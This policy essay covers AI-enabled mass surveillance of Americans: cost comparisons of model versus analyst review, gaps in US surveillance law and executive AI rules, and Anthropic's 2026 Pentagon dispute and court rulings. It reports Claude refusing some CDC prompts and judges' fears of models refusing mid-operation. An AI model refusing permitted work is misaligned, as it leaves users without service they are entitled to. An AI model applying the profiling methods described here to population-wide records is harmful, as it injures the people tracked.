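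The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) also suggests what agencies were doing or expected to do, since officials don't usually write rules for things that nobody is considering. Its list of sensitive uses includes labelling someone a suspected terrorist, identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI.

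The work underneath such uses is mostly clerical:

| Task | In an intelligence or police agency | In an ordinary office |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Turning intercepted messages into English | Turning a supplier's emails into English |
| Summarising | Reducing a year of someone's messages to a page | Reducing a year of complaints to a page |
| Linking records | Matching a phone number, a flight and a social media account to one person | Matching an order, an invoice and a delivery to one customer |
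| Ranking | Listing whom an officer should look at first | Listing which customers are likeliest to leave |

As with the hospital and the police unit, a capability threshold can't separate the two columns.

### How office work becomes surveillance

The harm arises when three conditions outside the model are met: an agency does this work on everybody, it uses records that people never meant to give it, and it can then act against them.

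Until recently, analysing personal data was too slow to do for everyone. The Internet Governance Project notes that the US government could already buy location data, browsing histories and financial records, but had trouble analysing them at scale. That difficulty protected people's privacy in practice, although no law guaranteed it.

Suppose an agency holds a 20,000-token file on each of one million people and has a model read every file and write a 500-token note on each person. Tokens are the word fragments that developers use to measure and price text, and 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 English words. Assume a list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is within the range that developers have charged for strong models. Reading the files would take 20 billion tokens and cost $100,000, and writing the notes would take 500 million tokens and cost $12,500.

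An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour just to read each file. At 2,000 hours a year, a million hours is 500 analyst-years. If each analyst costs $100,000 a year, the human reading costs $50 million, or about 440 times as much.

| | Model | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 11 cents | $50 |
| One million people, once | $112,500 | $50 million and 500 analyst-years |
| One million people, every week for a year | $5.9 million | $2.6 billion and 26,000 analyst-years |
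| 340 million people (roughly the US population), once | $38 million | $17 billion and 170,000 analyst-years |

The model's column excludes the cost of the data, the engineers, the secure computers and the staff who check the results. Even if those made the total ten times larger, the model would cost less than a fortieth as much as the analysts for the first million people. The agency could also use the model to repeat the exercise every week, and so notice when somebody makes a new friend or starts attending a mosque.

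Surveillance by human analysts has a safeguard that surveillance by a model lacks. If an agency needs 500 people to read a city's private records, any of them might refuse, complain to an inspector or talk to a journalist, whereas an agency using a model might need only a dozen people.

Ranking people also produces errors. Suppose 100 of the million are planning an attack, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. The agency then has a list of 10,089 people, of whom 9,999 are innocent. At an hour per person, analysts could check the whole list in about five analyst-years, so the agency may still find the exercise worthwhile. But the innocent people on the list could miss a flight, lose a job or be visited by the police.

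A better model makes fewer mistakes of this kind. But if the agency is looking for the organisers of lawful protests, a more accurate model does more harm, because it finds more of them. Whether a better model does more or less harm therefore depends on whom the agency is looking for, which a capability score doesn't measure.

### Asset gain

A developer that wanted to test for this sort of harm would also lack the agency's files. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, use the term "asset gain" in *Position* for the increase in capability from combining a model with special assets that its developers and testers did not have.

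Access to a government's secrets can make a model more capable without any further training by its developer. Users can also make it more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer or building better tools and software around it. A developer can partly anticipate these last two gains by spending more on tests and building good tools of its own, but it can't anticipate the effect of a government's secrets in this way.

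Goemans and colleagues' examples are mostly about weapons and cyberattacks. A government might combine a model with undisclosed software flaws, non-public data on pathogens, or its own expertise in nuclear physics. They note that outsiders can't easily estimate how much such assets add, but cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. That result indicates what is possible in principle, but it isn't an estimate for any particular government archive.

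An agency can gain a lot from using a model for surveillance even when the model's task is trivial. If a tester asks a model where a certain private citizen sleeps, it cannot answer. If the agency gives it three months of that person's phone locations, it can identify the person's home just by finding where the phone is most nights, with no improvement in its reasoning.

A developer could test the model on made-up phone records. It would probably learn that the model can do the job, as many older programs can, but not which real records the agency holds, how complete they are, or what they reveal once the agency joins them to tax files and intercepted messages. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor models after deployment or work with national security authorities on better tests. They accept that results from one partnership may not carry over to the next, because each government's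 assets are different.

They also observe that asset gain weakens model-level rules only for the few actors who hold restricted assets. This is some reassurance about a terrorist with a laptop, but those few actors are the main concern in mass surveillance.

Asset gain doesn't explain every case, however. Much of the data an agency would want on Americans is for sale, so a developer could buy it and run the test. Even if it did, no company's framework has a surveillance threshold that a bad result could cross.

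### What US law permits

US surveillance law mainly regulates how the government obtains information. It places far fewer limits on computer analysis of information an agency already holds.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar histories, which they collect through phone apps. Because the ruling concerned records that the government had demanded from a company, agencies can argue that it doesn't cover records they buy. The Internet Governance Project considers it "perfectly legal" for the authorities to acquire such data in bulk and analyse it with AI, even where the result amounts to mass surveillance of Americans.

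That is a little too sweeping. The Privacy Act of 1974, for instance, restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, although it has an exception for authorised law enforcement. But the purchase itself is a real gap, and campaigners want Congress to close it. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute calls it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew surveillance powers without banning purchases from brokers.

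Congress added **Section 702** to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules on whom agencies may target, what they may keep and how they may search it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews those rules and can approve the programme for up to a year. The government can then order companies to cooperate.

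Section 702 surveillance can target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects the messages Americans exchange with them, such as an email from a woman in Chicago to a target in Jakarta. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls attention to this "incidental" capture of Americans' communications. The programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

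Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress could not agree on a renewal, but collection continues. Under the transition rules, companies must obey existing court orders until those orders expire, which will be on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, which it could hardly obtain for hundreds of thousands of people. Each order will require probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

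Congress may well act first. The senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want a renewal before the new Congress sits in January, according to Sledge. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose that plan, and Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms. Reformers have long sought a warrant requirement.

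The warrant proposals concern searches for Americans. An agency that has collected the Chicago woman's email can now search for her name without a warrant if it follows the court-approved rules. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant for searches that use terms associated with Americans.

It isn't obvious how such a warrant rule would apply to a model. An agency could have a model read the entire collection and list the hundred people whose messages look most worrying, without typing in an American's name. A court might treat that as a search for every American in the collection, or for none of them. A legislator who wants the warrant rule to remain effective when agencies use AI would be wise to settle this in the text of the law.

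**Executive Order 12333**, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents have amended, governs intelligence work that FISA doesn't reach, including much of the collection that takes place entirely abroad. No court has to approve that collection. It can include Americans' messages, since they travel through foreign networks, and each agency handles Americans' information under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

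A president can also change the order without Congress. A week before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted the agencies to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

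Mass analysis can therefore be lawful at every step. An agency might buy a year of phone location data for everyone in a city and add public social media posts, messages it collected under Section 702 and intercepts from abroad. A model could link these records by name and rank people by their apparent ties to a foreign group. The agency would have to follow the rules for each source, and a court might object to linking some of the records. But no general US rule requires a warrant just because the resulting analysis covers a million people.

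This is also why the phrase "any lawful use" became so contentious in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A contract that permits any lawful use prohibits only the surveillance that is already illegal.

### The government's rules for its own use

For a time, the US government had written rules that depended directly on how AI was used. President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, and a framework listing sensitive uses accompanied it. The framework covered AI in national security systems, while a separate OMB memo covered the rest of the federal government.

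The 2024 White House framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" under the Constitution and US law. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Intelligence reports based entirely on AI output had to carry a warning saying so.

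Other uses counted as high-impact, such as putting people on a list of suspected terrorists if the label could affect their liberty, their job or their right to enter the country. Before any high-impact use, the agency had to write down its purpose, benefits and risks, and test the system in realistic conditions. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to go ahead. It also had to arrange human oversight, give staff a way to report misuse and, where practicable, have somebody outside the development team evaluate the system.

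Unlike a capability threshold, these use triggers could distinguish between uses of the same model. An agency could use a model to translate and summarise messages without triggering the precautions, but they would apply once it had the model rank the senders as security threats.

The wording left agencies a lot of discretion, though. An agency that tracks protesters both because they protest and because one of them once broke a window isn't acting "solely" on their exercise of rights. Each agency decided which category a use belonged to and could grant waivers. Nobody outside the government could sue over a breach. Agencies had 180 days to adopt the precautions, so the precautions became binding around late April 2025 and remained in effect for little more than a year.

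President Trump ended them on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" naturally describes a document written to carry out NSM-25.

The memorandum prohibits national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". "Unlawful" adds nothing to existing law, though "unauthorized" may add something if it covers breaches of an agency's internal rules. Neither term covers the city-wide analysis described above if the agency has a legal basis for each source and its superiors have approved the project.

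EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new memorandum for having no equivalent of the old lists. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many non-citizens. Both are fair criticisms of the text. But EPIC doesn't mention that the White House ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, which might restore some of what was lost. The White House wants that policy to be consistent with the rules for ordinary agencies "to the extent appropriate".

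Those ordinary rules come from OMB. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires federal agencies to take minimum precautions with high-impact AI and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risks. The memo doesn't apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, for which it refers agencies to other policies, such as the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI and the intelligence community's ethics principles. A companion memo on buying AI has a similar exclusion, according to the law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025).

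As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Rule | What it covers | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 national security framework | AI in national security systems | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | In force; bans unauthorised or unlawful surveillance but has no list of banned or high-impact uses |
| Replacement policy under NSPM-11 | AI in national security systems | Due by 3 September 2026, with a classified annex due the same day |
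| M-25-21 | Other federal uses of AI | In force; excludes national security systems |
| OMB's inventory of AI uses | Other federal uses of AI | In force; excludes national security systems and the intelligence community |

National security exclusions do the opposite of a use trigger, because they remove scrutiny from some of the uses with the highest stakes. OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers a benefits office that uses a model to rank a million people for possible fraud, but not an intelligence agency that uses the same model to rank the same people as possible spies. The EU AI Act also has a national security exemption.

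Which rules apply depends on whether the agency is federal and whether the system is a national security system, not simply on whether the work is intelligence or policing. An immigration agency's tracking software would come under M-25-21 unless it counts as a national security system. The rules in the table bind only federal agencies, so none of them apply to a city police department. The police data unit in the earlier example would be subject to state and local law, the courts and the terms of its vendor's contract.

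NSPM-11 also sets harsher consequences for companies than for agencies. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with time-limited exceptions. The policy requires, among other things, that no company be able to switch off or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum sets no comparable penalty for agencies that misuse AI, but makes commanders and agency heads responsible and leaves the rest to existing law.

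### The agencies' case

The agencies have a serious argument for using these models, which is that they could miss a warning in a message nobody has read or translated. McDaniel reports a government figure that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on information from Section 702. The figure doesn't show how much of that information was available elsewhere, but it suggests that the collection is useful for more than watching Americans. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, the White House also cites "surging demand" for AI among the agencies.

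Machine analysis might be better for privacy in some respects. If a model reads a million files and an analyst opens only the 10,000 it flags, nobody reads the other 990,000. Software can also log searches more reliably than an analyst. These benefits hold only if the agency deletes or locks away the files the model didn't flag, and somebody independent reads the logs.

Supporters of Section 702 can point to the surveillance court, the congressional intelligence committees and the 56 changes Congress made to the programme in 2024 as evidence of oversight. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers since then. The court's review is substantive, but it approves procedures for a year at a time, and its orders are classified when issued. In April, the leaders of the Senate intelligence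 committee asked for the court's reported March order to be released within 15 days. In late June, the Congressional Research Service found no sign of its release.

For AI in particular, the White House relies on testing and the chain of command. It ordered agencies to develop standard test methods and build a test range for national security uses. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, both see merit in this approach. Nguyen approves of requiring systems to work reliably and agencies to be able to cut them off when they go wrong. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House's rhetoric suggests, and agrees that responsibility should rest with people.

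Testing of this kind works well against a model's mistakes, but it does not stop a director from using a model that works as intended to produce an accurate list of the director's critics. Similarly, the chain of command can deal with an analyst who looks up a former partner, but less easily with a programme ordered by senior leadership.

Horowitz argues that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and says many doubt that this White House does. Nguyen thinks the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance, and wants Congress to write the limits into defence and intelligence legislation.

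## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree to two of those uses, and the government then tried to cut the company off from all federal business and from every defence contractor. The dispute is the main test so far of whether a developer can enforce its usage policy against a state customer. Judge Rita Lin describes the events in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), one of two conflicting rulings on the dispute.

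### Looser terms with two bans

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a group of models dedicated to national security customers.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon a more permissive usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human oversight. So a user trigger determined which policy applied, and the two remaining bans were use triggers.

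The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through software or see directly how the Pentagon used the models, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to follow them.

For about two years the Pentagon seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Lin found no record of any official calling Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute.

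### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defence), turned the demand into general policy. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

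Such a clause ties the contract to the law in force at the time. If the president changed Executive Order 12333 in June to allow a new kind of collection, a contract signed in January would cover it without being amended, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would not change. The clause also lets the customer's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and if the programme is classified, a court may never review their decision.

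From December to early March, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes their private negotiations as respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the bans. Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

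Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. As Lin later observed, these threats don't fit together well, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

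Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which on its face barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

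Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth mainly objected that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related argument that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend any sabotage.

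To support the veto argument, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Suppose 40 armed drones are 90 seconds from a warship, and the only system fast enough to respond to all of them relies on a model whose terms forbid it to fire without a person's approval. The captain would hardly have time to call Anthropic for an exception.

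The Pentagon also complained that the bans were vague. A senior official told Axios that both had considerable grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have restricted it little in practice. But a department can reasonably object to terms it does not plan to break, since it may not know where the boundary lies until it is in the middle of an operation.

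A separate worry was that a restricted model might fail during a mission. A milder failure had already occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but a similar delay in battle could get people killed.

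An "any lawful use" clause does little to prevent refusals, though the worry about them is serious. A model refuses because of how its developer trained it or because of safeguards in the surrounding software, not because of the contract's terms. If Anthropic had deleted both bans and changed nothing else, Claude might still have refused a legitimate request. A model might also carry out a request that the contract forbids. The Pentagon tests each Claude model on realistic scenarios before approving it, which should catch many refusals. Testing can't catch them all, and government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate like hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

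"Veto" also overstates what Anthropic could do. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already deployed. If Anthropic had found out that the Pentagon had broken the terms, it could at most have complained, gone to court or withheld its next model. Its real leverage was that the Pentagon could not easily replace it. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

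The Pentagon's distrust also grew out of a question about the military's use of Claude. According to the official, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the way the executive asked implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with industry partners outside routine technical conversations. Apparently referring to the same incident, Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the government acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

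A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask questions like this one to find out whether the customer is following its usage policy. Michael cited the question as one of his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk, which gives other suppliers a reason to avoid asking similar questions.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In the earlier example of a million personal files, a model made reading them hundreds of times cheaper, and the agency needed no new legal power to use the model. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

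Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. But he said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them.

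Anthropic trains and tests the models, so it is in a good position to judge their reliability, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should accept. As models improve, its objection to autonomous weapons should weaken, while its objection to surveillance may strengthen because better models make surveillance more effective.

If the law is out of date, Congress should update it, but that doesn't oblige a company to supply its product in the meantime. Anthropic was not claiming a power to forbid surveillance, and the Pentagon was free to buy a different model. Anthropic said that military decisions belong to the government and that it had never objected to a particular operation.

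The same freedom limits how much good the bans could do. If every other supplier accepts any lawful use, Anthropic can keep Claude out of a surveillance programme but can't stop the programme. Strong competition therefore gives the public less reason to rely on a supplier's ban, just as it gives Hegseth less reason to fear a supplier's veto.

### How loosely Anthropic drew its red lines

Some of Anthropic's supporters also thought its bans were unclear. Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the legal publication Lawfare, backed the company's lawsuit and called the government's conduct a gross abuse, but he argued in *The Situation* (Wittes, 2026) that neither ban had a clear meaning.

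People do not agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Wittes asked, for example, whether Anthropic would object to a system that shoots down missiles and drones by itself. Such a system aims at machines, but the falling debris regularly kills people. Wittes suspected that this part of the dispute was largely hypothetical, because the military does not currently use fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei was willing to help with research on them.

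The surveillance ban was the bigger problem because the Pentagon presumably had current uses for Claude that the ban might forbid. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in US surveillance law. It could cover legal large-scale surveillance, such as filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon's doors and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists, as well as plainly illegal practices, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants. Anthropic must have meant to forbid some lawful surveillance, since otherwise its ban would add nothing to the Pentagon's own terms, but it had not explained publicly which kinds.

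Wittes considered tying the ban to existing law, so that Claude could help with programmes that Congress has authorised, such as Section 702, but not with collection under Executive Order 12333. He rejected this because the statute mostly covers communications and would not, for instance, stop an agency from building a giant DNA database of Americans overseas.

He proposed instead that the ban apply to covert intelligence-gathering meant to collect bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process. It would cover satellites and stolen databases as well as phone calls, even where the collection is legal. It would not cover disease statistics or economic data that the government gathers openly, or the analysis of data that an agency already has.

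Most of this would improve on the phrase "mass surveillance", but the ban would lose much of its value if it excluded analysis. An agency can buy phone location data without a language model but needs one to analyse the data, and Wittes's wording would let Claude do that.

A narrower rule on analysis seems possible. Anthropic could forbid customers to use Claude to build profiles of large numbers of named Americans who are not under individual suspicion, wherever the data came from. The Pentagon could still study vaccination patterns or work out how many civilians live near a target, two of the uses that Wittes rightly wanted to protect.

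Wittes also pointed out that no contract with the military would stop immigration officers from using Claude to find and round up migrants. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to refuse to deal with the immigration agency at all, which would be a user trigger.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's main rivals were more accommodating. Axios reported that by mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users when the Pentagon used their models on unclassified systems. The Pentagon was negotiating with all three about classified systems and wanted "all lawful purposes" as the standard on both kinds of system. The senior official claimed that one of the three had already agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

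OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. But technical safeguards and contractual bans do different things. Software can block some requests even if the customer is dishonest, but it may be unable to distinguish a hospital's list of names and locations from a surveillance programme's.

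A surveillance clause is useful only if it forbids conduct that the law allows. One way to compare clauses is to apply each to the same case. Suppose an agency lawfully buys a year of phone location data for everyone in a city and asks a model to list the people who attended protests. The clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from any company's contract.

| Clause | Does it stop the model from making the list? |
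|---|---|
| The customer may use the model for any lawful purpose | No, if the agency's lawyers find a legal basis |
| The same, but the customer may not conduct unlawful surveillance | No, for the same reason |
| The customer may not conduct mass surveillance of Americans | Probably, though the agency could dispute what "mass surveillance" means |
| The customer may not covertly collect bulk data on Americans | No, because the model only analyses data that the agency already has |
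| The customer may not use purchased data to track Americans | Yes |

A list of statutes that the customer promises to obey would not stop the model from making the list of protesters either.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It challenged the one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law, in Lin's court in California. The other was under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington directly, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

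Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims.

The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly.

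Lin concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage and wanted to make a public example of a critic. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

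She also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms met the definition because they amounted to an "operational veto". On that reasoning, almost any supplier with a usage policy stricter than the law would be a potential saboteur. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which is quite different from openly insisting on a contract term.

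By then, little remained of the technical case for the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government could not show how. Once the Pentagon deploys a model, Anthropic can't access it or update it remotely. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before accepting. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. Lin noted that many other software suppliers could attempt something similar.

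Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures, but nothing in the record showed that he had, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and Lin found that this violated due process.

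The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling covers that order, the designation under the 2010 law and the agencies' implementation of Trump's ban.

Lin's ruling gives usage policies less protection than Anthropic's victory might suggest. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the court also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. If a developer kept the same two bans but never mentioned them in public, and the Pentagon let the developer's contract expire, Lin's reasoning about retaliation would probably not help the developer.

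### The appeals court's ruling

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

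On 25 September a panel upheld that designation by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk that the law covers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

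The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The conflict may be partly due to the different wording of the two statutes. The 2010 law requires a risk from an adversary, while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so a domestic company with no hostile intent fits the 2018 definition more easily. Even so, "sabotage" and "manipulation" are odd words for a restriction that a supplier writes into its contract and defends publicly. The majority's concern about built-in refusals is closer to the statute's subject, because a refusal does affect how a system works. But that concern is a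 stronger reason to avoid relying on a poorly tested model than to object to a ban on mass surveillance.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson addressed the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, where Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

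| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk | No | The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that it was |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
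| What follows | Agencies may not carry out Trump's ban, and contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them |

If both rulings stand, a company that refuses an "any lawful use" clause risks losing the contract it was negotiating, and the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using the company's models in their work for the department. Before Lin's first order, Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The surviving designation is narrower than those measures, but a smaller developer with few other customers might well accept the clause to avoid it.

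### The rehearing petition and the open questions

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

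Neither court required Anthropic to give up its bans or the Pentagon to accept them. The rulings also leave open what "mass surveillance" means in a usage policy and what Anthropic could recover if a government customer agreed to such a ban and then broke it.

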